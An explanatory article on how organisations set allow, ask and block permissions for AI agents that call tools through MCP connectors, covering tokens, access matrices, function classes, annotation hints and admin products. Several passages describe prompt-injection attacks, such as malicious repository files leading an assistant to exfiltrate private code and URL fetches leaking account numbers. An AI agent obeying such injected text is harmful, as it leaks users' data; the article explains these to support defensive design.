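# Structuring permissions for AI agents that use tools in many software services

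## What a permission for an AI agent controls

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools over several steps to complete a task. A tool is one operation, such as searching tickets or deleting a file. In workplaces, agents mostly get their tools through connectors. A connector links the agent to one service, such as a mail system or code repository, and exposes that service's tools. Some products call a connector an app. Whoever runs the agent has to decide, for each tool or group of tools, whether a call runs automatically, waits for a person's approval or cannot run. These three permission states are usually called allow, ask and block.

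Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which applications discover and call tools that servers offer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. In early 2026, *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to the protocol, called it the de facto standard (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026). In their July release post, the protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The details below follow the version they released that month.

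### The path of one tool call

Suppose a support worker asks an agent to find the customer who complained about a late refund and reply that the money is on its way. If all goes well, the company's mail server sends the email a minute later. Several parties handle the request in between, and each has a different view of it.

The process starts with the model, which receives the request and a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its inputs. The model then produces a structured call, which contains a tool's name, such as `send_message`, and arguments for the recipient and the text. This call is only output, and nothing has happened in the mail system yet. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them based on its understanding of the context. The model can also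 decline to make a call, but a policy cannot rely on it to decline, because its choice depends on all the text in its context, including text that strangers wrote.

That output goes to the host, the application that runs the model and forwards its tool calls. The host has more information than any other checkpoint on the path because, under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with it. The host also enforces security policy and handles consent. It can therefore drop the call, or hold it and show it to the support worker, who can compare the draft with what he or she asked for. The protocol's specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call and that the host show the inputs before sending them, but it doesn't require either or prescribe a particular way of involving the user. A reviewer who wants to know whether a system using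 the protocol asks anyone for approval therefore has to check the host.

Next, the mail server's connector receives the tool name and the arguments. In MCP terms, the host runs one client for each server, and the server exposes the tools. The connector should not receive the whole conversation or anything from the other connectors, so it cannot check whether the support worker wanted this mail or something else prompted it. It can validate the inputs, limit the rate of calls and apply its own access rules. An organisation can also run its own checkpoint, called a gateway, between the host and the connector. Since the July revision, calls over the web carry the tool's name in a request header, according to the Model Context Protocol release post. A gateway can therefore refuse `send_message` without parsing the rest of the message.

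The request also carries a token. Most services issue tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets an application act on someone's account without holding that person's password. An OAuth scope is a named permission attached to the token, such as `files:read`. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the authorization server identifies who is asking and determines what they were granted, while the Model Context Protocol (MCP) server checks whether the token is valid there and whether policy allows the call. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the token in every web request. An invalid or expired token gets a 401 error. A token that lacks the necessary scope should get a 403 error that names the missing scope.

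A refusal of that second kind may not be final. A client acting for a user should respond by requesting a new token with more scopes, which the specification calls step-up authorization. An administrator who relies on narrow scopes therefore needs to know who can approve wider ones. Scopes can also be missing, because authorization is optional in MCP, and connectors that run on the user's machine and communicate over standard input and output take their credentials from the local environment. A review of OAuth scopes alone will miss those connectors.

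The service itself makes the last check. The connector calls it with a second token, issued by the service's own authorization server. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the connector to pass along the token it received from the host. The mail system checks the account's rights and either sends the mail or refuses. It has information about the account, the operation and the object, but none about the conversation. If a connector passes the host's token through anyway, the service may be unable to identify the caller. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that the service's logs can then show requests that appear to come from some other source.

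The host has the context for why a call is being made, but a refusal by the service that receives the call is the hardest to get around. A block in the host stops only the calls that pass through it. The same token still works if another application or a thief uses it.

### Four decisions behind one switch

A product may present all of this as a single switch: connect mail, yes or no. At least four decisions sit behind it.

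| Decision | Where someone makes it | What happens if it is too loose |
|---|---|---|
| Which services can the agent reach? | Network allowlist; list of enabled connectors | The agent sends data to a site that nobody approved |
| Whose account does the connector use? | Sign-in, and the token that results | Every user of the agent gains the reach of one powerful shared account |
| Which operations are available? | Tool list in the host; scopes on the token; the account's own rights | An agent meant for searching can also delete |
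| When must a person approve? | Approval rule in the host | A mail goes out before anyone reads it |

NVIDIA's reference design, *Enterprise Tool Access Model*, treats network reach, the service's own credentials, and the class of action as independent layers that must all allow an action before the agent can take it. It adds human review on top of these layers. For mail and messaging, the design lets the agent search, read, summarise and draft, but requires review before it sends anything. Policy limits the agent to a subset of the end user's permissions. A separate proxy holds the credentials and calls the service, so the credentials never enter the agent's process.

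The layers should be considered separately because each can fail on its own. If a token's scope covers the whole mailbox but the host offers the model only a search tool, the agent cannot send mail. Someone who steals the token still can, so the risk from theft is as large as if the agent could send mail too. If the host offers a send tool but the token does not permit sending, the call fails at the connector or the service with an error that will confuse the user but do no harm. Requiring approval delays a call and may prevent it, but once the support worker approves, the call runs with all the authority the token grants.

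Tools and scopes also differ in how finely they divide actions. One scope, such as `files:write`, might cover separate tools for creating, overwriting and deleting files. An MCP server may list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit, but a service need not have a scope for each distinction an administrator cares about.

### The access matrix, and how people have shortened it

The underlying question of who may do what to which thing is much older than agents, and its standard form comes from Lampson (1971), in *Protection*. Lampson imagined a table. Each row is a domain, meaning a context with its own set of powers, such as a user or a running program. Each column is an object to protect. The cell where row *d* meets column *x*, written A(*d*, *x*), holds a set of access attributes such as "read" and "write". When *d* attempts an operation on *x*, the system looks in the cell and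 refuses if the operation is not there. For the support worker, part of the table might look like this:

| | Support mailbox | Refund tickets | Customer database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support worker | read, draft, send | read, write | read |
| Agent working for that person | read, draft | read, write | (empty) |
| Database administrator | (empty) | read | read, write, delete |

Lampson noted that most cells in a real matrix are empty, so systems do not store it whole. They can store it by row, as a list of what each domain may reach, or by column, as an access control list attached to each object that records who may use it. Each entry in a domain's list is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) describe in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* as an unforgeable ticket. An OAuth token is close to a capability, while the sharing settings on a folder are an access control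 list. An agent's access usually depends on both capabilities and access control lists, which is one reason no single screen shows all of it.

Some attributes in Lampson's matrix carry a "copy flag", which lets a domain pass that access on to others. Lampson pointed out that without control over copying, nobody could stop a program still full of bugs from giving access away. An agent with a tool that changes sharing settings could also give access away, and "write" describes such a tool poorly.

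The matrix can become very large. A company with 500 employees and 300 tools would have to fill 150,000 cells, and more if it set permissions for individual mailboxes or folders. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, proposed a simpler method for civilian organisations. Administrators attach permissions to roles, such as "support staff", and make people members of those roles. Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn (1995) argued that this greatly simplifies the management of authorization. Attribute-based control is more flexible. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define it for US federal agencies as a system that evaluates attributes of the subject, the object, the operation and sometimes the surroundings against a policy. Such a rule could let an agent edit a ticket only if the ticket belongs to the person who started the task. Attributes can express conditions that roles cannot,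 but the rules are harder to read and someone has to keep the labels accurate.

Roles shorten the list of rows, but they don't determine how to group the 300 tools. Deciding that is much of the work of structuring permissions for agents.

Two design principles guide how to fill the cells, and the classic statement of both is in the first part of Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*. Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it applies even to a program that everyone trusts. Fail-safe defaults means that access is denied unless a rule allows it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice, because an entry missing from a list of allowed calls makes a legitimate call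 fail and somebody complains, while an entry missing from a list of forbidden calls lets a harmful call succeed, perhaps unnoticed. For example, an administrator who blocks every tool with "delete" in its name might overlook one called `purge_records`, which the agent could still use.

The same text has two more principles that agents make harder to follow. Complete mediation requires a check on every access and scepticism about reusing earlier answers, as an "always allow" button does. Psychological acceptability requires controls that people can routinely use correctly, which counts against even a perfect policy if it has 150,000 cells.

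### Why agents strain controls built for people

In an ordinary application, the person who clicks "send" has chosen to send. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that with an agent, the user who made the request, the actor that picks the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call may all be different. Older controls still work on each call, but they were not designed for this separation, which causes problems in several places.

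Agents combine services at run time. An agent asked to prepare a status update may read a salary figure in the file store and then write it into a ticket that customers can open. Both calls are within its permissions, and neither service has a record of the call to the other. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog (March 2026) notes that users routinely mix tools from several servers, so the risk is a property of the session rather than of any single server. Administrators who set permissions service by service have no obvious place to put a rule about sessions.

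Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text in the content it reads for instructions. This happens because the model receives instructions and content as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Shen and colleagues describe a case from early 2025 in which attackers put malicious files in public repositories on the code-hosting service GitHub. When a developer's assistant read one of those files, the text caused it to call a second tool and take data out of private repositories. Access checks alone do little to prevent this, because the token is valid and the account has the right to read those repositories. Security researchers call this pattern the confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Surapani and colleagues therefore class prompt injection as a way of bypassing authorization. They point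 out that a mailbox both needs protection and can deliver hostile instructions.

Agents often hold their user's full authority. An employee of ten years may still have access to the folders of every project they ever joined, because they never open them and nobody has removed the access. An agent on the same account can search all the folders in minutes, and will do so if a question seems to call for it. The employee had this excess access before the agent arrived, but habit and lack of time kept it mostly harmless. Connectors can add further excess access. Surapani and colleagues cite research which found that MCP servers frequently run with broad access to the machine they are on.

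### The design problem

A study that Surapani and colleagues cite counted 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories created between November 2024 and February 2026, and found that a growing share of them take actions. No single organisation connects more than a small fraction of these tools, but a dozen services with 25 tools each add up to 300, and a server may change its tools at any time.

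Each service also describes its permissions in its own terms. One may separate drafting from sending, another may include deletion in "write", and a database may offer a single tool that runs any query. Tool names do little to clarify these differences. The Model Context Protocol specification lists `getUser`, `DATA_EXPORT_v2` and `admin.tools.list` as valid names, and two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. A server can declare how a tool behaves in labels called annotations, but these count as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

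Suppose two administrators with other duties have to review 300 tools. At five minutes each, the review takes 25 hours, and they have to start again whenever a vendor ships an update. They need a small set of rules that produces a defensible decision for every call, including calls to tools whose descriptions neither of them has read.

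## Sorting tools by what they do

The two administrators can keep the number of rules small by sorting the 300 tools into function classes, which are sets of tools that do the same kind of thing in any service. The running example uses four classes: read, write, send outside, and delete or administer. Every later rule depends on this sorting, because a policy that lets the agent read freely also lets it freely run any tool misfiled as "read".

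### Building the inventory

For a connector that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the inventory starts with a `tools/list` request, which returns each tool's name, description, input schema and any annotations. An administrator may have to fetch this list directly. In March 2026 the MCP blog reported that no client let users filter tools by annotation or displayed annotations in approval prompts.

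A server's tool list can be incomplete. The Model Context Protocol specification allows the list to arrive in pages, so a script that reads only the first page will miss tools. A server may also filter the list by the caller's scopes, so the request has to use the same access the agent will have. Two servers can share both a server name and a tool name, so each row of the inventory also needs the connector's address. Tools built into the host, such as a command shell, aren't on any server's list and have to be added by hand.

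The class then comes from a few questions about the worst call that the tool accepts:

1. Can any call destroy data beyond easy recovery, or change who has access to what? If so, the tool belongs in delete or administer.
2. Can any call carry information to a person or system outside the organisation? If so, it belongs in send outside.
3. Can any call create or change anything else? If so, it belongs in write.
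4. If all the answers are no, it belongs in read.

A tool can have more than one label. For example, a `close_account` tool might erase a customer's records and also email the customer. The inventory should keep both labels, and the stricter of the two permissions should apply.

Each row also needs the evidence for its label and the name of someone who vouches for it. The best evidence is a limit that the service itself enforces, such as a database account without the right to delete, because it holds whatever the tool's code does. Reading the code comes next, or running the tool on a test account and checking the service's audit log, although a trial shows only what happened with the arguments someone tried. The vendor's documentation is weaker, and the tool's own name and description are weaker still. For the support team's agent, part of the inventory might look like this:

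| Connector and tool | Class | Evidence | Who vouches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail: `search_messages` | Read | Token has a read-only scope | Mail administrator |
| Mail: `send_message` | Send outside | Vendor's documentation | Mail administrator |
| Tickets: `set_priority` | Write | Trial on a test ticket | Support lead |
| Tickets: `add_comment` | Send outside | Trial: customers can see comments | Support lead |
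| Files: `share_folder` | Delete or administer | Vendor's documentation | File administrator |
| Files: `sync_items` | Not yet classified | Name only | Nobody |

A tool's name is a poor guide to what it does. The tool in the `add_comment` row, for example, would be an ordinary write in a staff-only ticket system. A tool that nobody vouches for should stay under the strictest rule until somebody does. Since a server's tool list may change, each row also needs a date and a copy of the tool definition the reviewer saw.

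### The four behaviour hints

The server's annotations may already include some of this sorting. The Model Context Protocol schema defines four true-or-false hints about a tool's behaviour and sets a default for any hint the server's author omits.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | Use in assigning a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Suggests read |
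| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates; false means it only adds | True | Suggests delete, but may also cover overwriting |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False | None; it helps a client decide whether to retry |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with external entities | True | Suggests send outside, but also covers web search |

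The destructive and idempotent hints have meaning only when the tool is not read-only. A client that follows the cautious defaults assumes that a tool without annotations changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with outside systems. A developer who wants a tool treated less cautiously has to set the hints explicitly.

The hints fit the four function classes only roughly. `openWorldHint` covers both taking in text from strangers and sending data to them, which call for different rules. Its meaning also depends on where the server runs, because "external" can mean outside the company network or outside one machine. No hint covers administration. Adding a person to a confidential folder is an additive change, so a tool's author could honestly set `destructiveHint` to false even if the tool exposes the folder to a stranger.

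A vendor can fill in the hints mechanically. *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026) describes how StackOne, a connector company, gives every action one or more of five effects (read, write, delete, search and execute) and derives the hints from them. A tool counts as read-only if all its effects are read or search, and as destructive if any effect is delete. StackOne always sets `openWorldHint` to true because all its tools call outside providers, so the hint is accurate but doesn't distinguish between them. The rule for the destructive hint doesn't mention "execute", so an administrator should check what StackOne's `run_query` tool reports. Authors can override the derived hints by hand.

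### Why the specification distrusts its own labels

The protocol added these hints in its revision of 26 March 2025. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, agreed during the debate that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but asked how a client would use a flag known to be untrustworthy. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display title. The compromise was to call everything a hint and require clients to treat hints as untrusted by default. Each client then decides how much weight to give them, based on the information it has about the server.

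The same party writes a tool's annotations and its code, and the protocol has no check that the two match. A developer can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. Under the schema, clients should therefore never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

According to the blog post, most clients treat every installed server as trusted. An administrator should require more than installation, because people install servers to try them out. A reasonable standard is that the organisation runs the server or has a contract with the company that does, and that somebody has checked a sample of the server's labels against what its tools do.

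### Proposed additions and their status

People who run MCP in production have found that the four hints are not enough. Five proposals for new annotations or closely related features were open in March 2026. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post dated 13 March, described two hints that would help with the function classes. `egressHint` would mark tools that can send data outside the system, separating them from tools that only take in outside content. `reversibleHint` would distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently.

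The same post describes a broader proposal, SEP-1913, which would label the results of calls as well as the tools. A session's sensitivity could then rise as the agent read confidential material, but never fall. Another proposal, SEP-1862, concerns tools that do several things. An article on DEV Community gives the example of a `manage_files` tool that can both read and delete. A fixed label has to cover the worst case, so the tool looks dangerous even when it only reads. Under SEP-1862, the client could send the server the intended arguments and get back labels for that call. These labels would still come from the server, so the client would have to trust them as much as it does a fixed label.

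None of the annotation proposals are in the protocol yet. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the July revision, lists no change to the four hints. In April the maintainers chartered an interest group to consider the proposals together, but the *Tool Annotations Charter* allows it only to make recommendations. As of late November, none of the proposals were on the protocol's list of accepted and final proposals.

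New hints about tool behaviour are unlikely to arrive soon. The roadmap that Model Context Protocol (2026) updated on 16 November sets the next release for 30 March 2027, closes the review of proposals in mid-January, and does not include such hints among its deliverables. The annotations it mentions are a different kind, which mark the intended audience and priority of content. Proposals outside the priority areas can still succeed, but they face a longer queue. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, each also needs a sponsor, normally a working group, and maintainers close any proposal that has none after 180 days. An administrator writing a policy now should plan around the existing four hints.

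An organisation that runs both the server and the client can already store the function class in each tool definition. The definition's `_meta` field accepts private keys, such as `com.example/function-class`. Clients from other vendors would ignore the key.

### How many tools carry usable labels

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, measured how servers use the four hints. They took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026, which held 18,688 distinct servers. They excluded about half, which had no remote address, because checking them would have meant running their code. They sent an anonymous `tools/list` request to the other 9,234. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, and nearly all the rest failed to connect. They recorded 98,291 tools, with a median of 11 per server, without calling any of the tools.

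In this census, 26.0% of tools had no annotation and 61.7% had all four hints set. However, one publisher ran 1,274 of the responding servers and supplied 45.0% of the tools, every one with all four hints set. Without that publisher, 47.2% of tools had no annotation and 30.3% had all four hints. The figures without that publisher are the better guide for an administrator about to connect a server from anyone else.

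The destructive hint is the most relevant to deletion but the least informative. Servers set it on 65.8% of tools, but mostly on tools they also marked as read-only, where it has no meaning. Only 12.9% of tools had a destructive hint that applied, and 3.1% were marked as destructive. Without the dominant publisher, these shares were 11.7% and 3.2%. The hint will therefore rarely help anyone separate dangerous writes from harmless ones.

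The census is limited as evidence about workplaces. It counts every public tool equally, whether thousands of people use it or none. It leaves out servers that run on the user's own machine. Commercial connectors to large business services may also have better labels than the census suggests. And because the census measures only what authors declared, a tool whose four hints are all wrong still counts as fully annotated.

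### How often descriptions and code disagree

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how accurately developers describe their tools. The study covered 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. For each tool, the researchers' software collected the name, the input schema, the description and the code that runs when an agent calls it. A language model then compared the description with the code twice, with one prompt asking whether they were consistent and another asking whether they were inconsistent. If the answers conflicted, a third prompt decided between them. Both initial prompts were needed because the first alone missed more than half of the real mismatches in a hand-labelled sample, while the second raised many false alarms.

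About 11% of the tools had no description. Among the 17,030 tools whose descriptions could be compared with their code, the software found 1,907 mismatches, or 11.2%. At least one mismatch appeared in 35% of all the servers. The most common kind (35.4% of mismatches) was a description that included more than the code could do, which mostly makes tasks fail. Side effects missing from the description made up 24.8%, and these matter more for permissions.

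The true rate is probably a little higher. The researchers checked 200 tools that the software had passed as consistent and found five that were not. If 2.5% of all the tools it passed were inconsistent, the software missed nearly 380 mismatches. After allowing for false alarms, the true rate would be about 13%, but this estimate is rough because it rests on five cases.

Some of the individual cases would defeat an administrator who sorted tools by description:

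- One developer described a database tool as running queries "safely", but the code runs any SQL command and commits the changes.
- A tool for converting a "local" PDF file uploads the file to an outside service.
- The description of a tool for placing orders on an exchange mentions a confirmation prompt that the code does not contain.
- A tool described as a simple echo adds a secret key to its reply.

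Shi and colleagues compared code with descriptions rather than with annotations, so their work does not measure how often `readOnlyHint` is wrong. But the same developers write both descriptions and annotations, and many of the mismatches look like neglect, such as a description that nobody updated after the code changed. There is no obvious reason hints would stay accurate longer. Python servers from public marketplaces may also be less well maintained than the connectors a company buys.

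The 8.3% of servers with three or more mismatched tools accounted for 60.3% of the mismatches. An administrator can therefore check a few tools on each server and, on finding a false label, stop relying on that server's other labels until someone has checked them all. Ordinary security scanners are a poor substitute for these checks. Of 197 confirmed mismatches, Snyk's Agent Scan raised an alert of medium severity or higher for 50, and the code scanner Semgrep flagged five.

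### Hard cases

Some tools are hard to classify even when their descriptions are accurate. Splitting such a tool or limiting what it can access is often better than debating its class.

A general SQL tool such as `run_query` accepts any database command. It can count yesterday's refunds or drop the customer table, so it belongs in delete or administer. Having the host search commands for words such as "DROP" repeats the mistake of blocking tools by name, since there are many ways to write a harmful command. It is better to give the tool a database account that can only read selected tables. The account's rights are then the evidence that the tool belongs in read. Some databases let a query call functions that write files or open network connections, so the account must lack those rights too. If the agent also has to change data, a separate tool with fixed fields, such as `update_refund_status`,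 can go in write.

A tool that can fetch any web page belongs in the "send outside" class, even though its author could honestly set `readOnlyHint` to true. The agent chooses the address, and an address can hold data. If text injected into an email leads the model to fetch a page on an attacker's site with a customer's account number at the end of the address, the request itself gives the attacker the number. A version that reaches only a fixed list of sites, such as the company's own documentation, can go in the "read" class, as long as the list leaves out sites where strangers can collect data from incoming requests. For both versions, the inventory should note that the tool brings in text from outside, because that affects which other tools can safely run in the same session.

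A tool that runs code can do whatever its environment permits, so its class should depend on that environment. The Model Context Protocol blog describes a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that ran code on the user's machine, and it calls the code tool the linchpin of the attack. Code that runs on a user's laptop, with network access and saved passwords, belongs in both "delete or administer" and "send outside". If it runs in a disposable container with no network, no credentials and only a copy of the files it needs, "write" is enough. An organisation that needs both environments can offer them as two tools with different names, so that its rules can apply to each separately.

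Moving a file to the trash counts as a write if the user can restore it for a known period and the agent cannot empty the trash. If the same tool accepts an argument such as `permanent: true`, it belongs in delete or administer until the connector's developer splits it or the host refuses that argument. Restoring an item does not undo what other people did in the meantime. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a supplier who acts on an offer before the sender withdraws it. Deleting a calendar event can have a similar effect if the calendar notifies everyone invited, and a tool that notifies outside guests in this way also belongs in send outside.

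Creating a draft normally counts as a "write", because a person still has to send it. But if the marketing team has set its mail system to send everything in a certain folder at nine each morning, a `create_draft` tool that can save to that folder belongs under "send outside". Reading the connector's code would not reveal this, because the automatic sending is set up in the mail system. Whoever manages those settings should therefore vouch for the label. The simplest way to keep drafting separate from sending is to confine the agent's drafts to a folder that no automatic process reads. Software teams face the same problem when saving a change to a certain branch of the code automatically publishes it to customers.

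### What an untrusted label is good for

Hosmer's objection is still persuasive. If a server might lie, its labels are no evidence that its tools are safe, and a policy that uses them to relax a rule gives the server's author control over that rule. The usual reply is that a policy can still use untrusted labels to add restrictions. An author gains little by falsely marking a tool as destructive, and believing the false label leads only to some unnecessary caution.

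This reply is correct but less useful than it first appears. The defaults already treat an unlabelled tool as destructive and able to interact with outside systems. A host that follows these defaults and ignores hints from untrusted servers already gives those servers' tools the strictest treatment, so a warning from such a server changes nothing. Read literally, the schema also rules out using these hints to either loosen or tighten restrictions.

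The labels are more useful to the administrator than to the host. If the inventory lists `sync_items` under write because of its name, but the server marks it as destructive, someone should review it. A changed label is also a reason for review, for example when a tool is no longer labeled read-only. The Model Context Protocol blog similarly says that policy engines can use hints that are not fully reliable if they check them against other signals. A workable rule is that an untrusted label can justify reviewing a tool or moving it to a stricter class, but moving it to a looser class requires independent evidence.

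As with Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, people complain about a label that is too strict but may not notice one that is too loose. Too many strict labels also do harm, because people who see constant prompts stop reading them. The most harmful mistake is wrongly putting a tool in the read class, because those tools are the most likely to run without anyone watching. This is probably worst for a tool that sends data outside, because nobody can recall a customer list once it has left, whereas a backup can often restore a deleted file. Mislabeling a tool that changes access rights is nearly as bad, because one call can permit many others.

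Reviewers should therefore start with the tools that look read-only. Suppose these make up 180 of the company's 300 tools. In the study by Shi and colleagues, about 2.8% of the tools with usable descriptions had undeclared side effects as their main fault. At that rate, about five of the 180 would have side effects that their descriptions omit. Checking all 180 at five minutes each takes 15 hours, but using a read-only token or database account can remove whole groups from the queue.

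## Choosing between grouping by function and grouping by connector

Once every tool has a label, an administrator can group permissions in two ways. Grouping by function sets one permission for a function class across all connectors, such as blocking deletion everywhere. Grouping by connector sets one permission for all of a service's tools, such as allowing the ticket system and blocking payroll. Products tend to put one of these groupings on the main settings screen and the other a level below it, so the choice of product may determine which one an organization uses without anyone having discussed it.

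### Products that start with the connector

As of early December 2026, the owner of a Claude Team or Enterprise account sets tool permissions one service at a time. According to Anthropic, the owner selects a connector in the organisation's settings and opens its Tools tab, which groups tools into types such as read-only and write or delete. The owner then sets each type, or each single tool, to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". These settings apply to everyone who uses the connector, and individual users cannot override them. An owner who wants agents to search mail but never send it sets that rule in the mail connector, and has to set similar rules for other services separately in each connector.

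Enterprise accounts can also use roles to give each staff group its own settings. Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans* describes a screen that lists the organisation's connectors under a row called "All connectors". That row sets a baseline, which an administrator can override for one connector or for single tools within it. In Anthropic's example, a role can search the issue tracker Jira after approval and do nothing else there. However, the "All connectors" row applies one level to every tool, so an administrator who wants to allow reading and block deletion everywhere has to set that rule in each connector.

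ChatGPT's admin console also organizes permissions by service first. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, an administrator opens a plugin (a package that can contain apps) and chooses which read and write actions each app may offer. For apps that lack these controls, the administrator can decide only who gets the app. A separate setting determines when ChatGPT asks a person before using an app. This setting has a workspace-wide default based on function, such as reading without asking but asking before any change, which an administrator can override for individual apps.

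### Products that start with the function

Atlassian, which makes Jira and the wiki Confluence, groups permissions for its MCP server by function first and then by app. As of December 2026, the administrators' Permissions tab has three rows, for read, write and search, and each row covers all of the organisation's Atlassian apps. If an administrator blocks writing, users of any AI client that connects through the server get an error that names the blocked permission. Under "Edit details", the administrator can set exceptions for single apps, such as allowing writing in Jira but blocking it in Confluence. The status of the write row then changes to "Partially allowed".

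The table has no row for deletion or for sending things outside. An administrator who wants agents to edit tickets but never delete them can't set that rule in the table, and has to check Atlassian's list of supported tools to see whether the server offers deletion. The table also has no "ask" state, so any approval has to come from the host.

Oracle's cloud platform has a more developed version. Its administrators write policies as sentences, each using a verb to set what a group of people can do with a type of resource. Oracle's *Verbs* lists four verbs, and each includes the permissions of the ones before it. The last column below, taken from Oracle's *Details for Connector Hub*, shows what each verb covers in Connector Hub, a service that moves data between other cloud services.

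| Verb | Intended for | What it adds | What it adds in Connector Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Outside auditors | Listing resources without their confidential content | Listing the data flows and their work logs |
| Read | Internal auditors | The resource itself and any details users attached to it | Opening one flow's definition |
| Use | Everyday users | Working with existing resources, usually including updates | Updating a flow, or switching it on or off |
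| Manage | Administrators | All remaining permissions | Creating, deleting or moving a flow |

An administrator using these verbs picks one level per group instead of deciding on each of the 12 Connector Hub operations that need a permission. The verbs can also cover any range of resources. Oracle's *Security Policy Examples* includes a policy grouped by function, which lets internal auditors inspect every resource the company has, and one grouped by service, which lets database administrators manage only databases.

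Cumulative permission levels work less well for agents than for auditors. An agent that sends appointment reminders needs to send mail but not read the mailbox. When cumulative levels run from reading to managing, any level that allows sending also allows reading.

GitHub offers the simplest function rule, a read-only mode for its MCP server, and recommends it for safe exploration. In the talk *Scaling GitHub for your Agents*, Morrow (2026), the engineer who leads the server's development, says the mode corresponds directly to `readOnlyHint`. About 17% of users turned it on. GitHub had also grouped its tools by product area, such as issues or pull requests, so that people could load only the groups they needed. Most users never changed the configuration, even though it took only a small edit to a text file. GitHub responded by cutting the default set from a peak of more than 100 tools to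 about 40. Many of these users are developers setting up their own tools, and an administrator with a duty to set policy may be more diligent. Even so, the default will probably govern more calls than any exceptions people could add.

### Counting the settings

Consider an illustrative company with 12 connectors, 5 staff groups and 240 tools. Of the tools, 150 read, 60 write, 18 send outside and 12 delete or administer. The number of permissions that somebody has to set depends on the structure:

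| Structure | Calculation | Settings | Time to review at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| By tool | 240 tools × 5 groups | 1,200 | 20 hours |
| By connector and function | 12 connectors × 4 classes × 5 groups | 240 | 4 hours |
| By connector | 12 connectors × 5 groups | 60 | 1 hour |
| By function | 4 classes × 5 groups | 20 | 20 minutes |

The grid of connectors and functions happens to have as many settings as the company has tools. Fewer of those settings would matter in practice, because some connectors have no tools in some classes. For example, if the 12 delete or administer tools belong to seven connectors, the other five need no setting for that class.

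The number of settings also grows at a different rate in each structure. A thirteenth connector adds 5 settings when grouping by connector and 20 in the grid, but none when grouping by function. A sixth staff group adds 12 settings when grouping by connector, 48 in the grid and 4 when grouping by function.

Fewer settings make oversight easier mainly because a reviewer can get one answer to a question about the whole company. Suppose an auditor asks which agents can delete anything. With grouping by function, the administrator checks five settings for the class that covers deletion, one for each staff group. If all five are "block", no agent can call a tool in that class through the host. With grouping by connector, the administrator has to check 60 settings, and an "allow" on the file store doesn't show whether it has a deletion tool, so the administrator also has to open that connector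 and look.

A company whose product groups permissions by connector can still work out which permitted tools can delete data. In Claude, an administrator can view a member's effective role, which according to Anthropic shows the permission level for each connector and the role that grants it. Anthropic's *Permissions*, part of the documentation for its administrative API, describes grants for single tools, for connectors and for all connectors. A script could match those grants against the company's tool inventory and list every permitted tool that can delete data, though the list's accuracy would depend on the inventory's labels.

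Keeping the number of decisions small can also discourage people from granting too much access. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems for letting users set agent permissions and notes that people who face too many prompts often grant too much. That observation concerns users answering prompts, but an administrator with 1,200 rows to fill has a similar reason to select them all and click "allow". Twelve of the systems were designed to reduce what users had to specify, but none fully combined low effort with formally defined rules and predictable enforcement.

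### The cost of labelling

Grouping by function moves the work from granting permissions to labelling tools. The company needs 20 settings, but it also needs 240 correct labels. At five minutes per tool, labelling takes 20 hours, as long as reviewing all 1,200 individual settings at a minute each.

Labelling tools by function saves work when several staff groups share the labels. With *G* groups, setting permissions by tool takes 240 × *G* decisions, while grouping by function takes 240 + 4 × *G*. For one group, that is 240 decisions against 244, so labelling saves nothing. For two groups it is 480 against 248, and for the company's five groups it is 1,200 against 260. A small firm where everyone has the same permissions therefore gains little from function classes except a quick answer for auditors.

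Grouping by connector avoids the need to label individual tools only if the administrator applies one setting to each connector. Once the mail connector has separate settings for reading and sending, someone has to decide which of its tools read and which send. Claude and ChatGPT present tools already sorted, so their administrators rely on labels that someone else assigned.

A language model can draft the labels. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a gateway in which a model reads each tool's name, description and input schema and labels the tool's consequences. The gateway then applies rules such as "never delete" to every tool with the matching label. To test the labels, Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers and had three people independently label 120 of them, including many that were ambiguous or high-stakes. On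 100 tools not used to tune the model's instructions, the model matched the people's main label for 90% and their complete set of labels for 69%.

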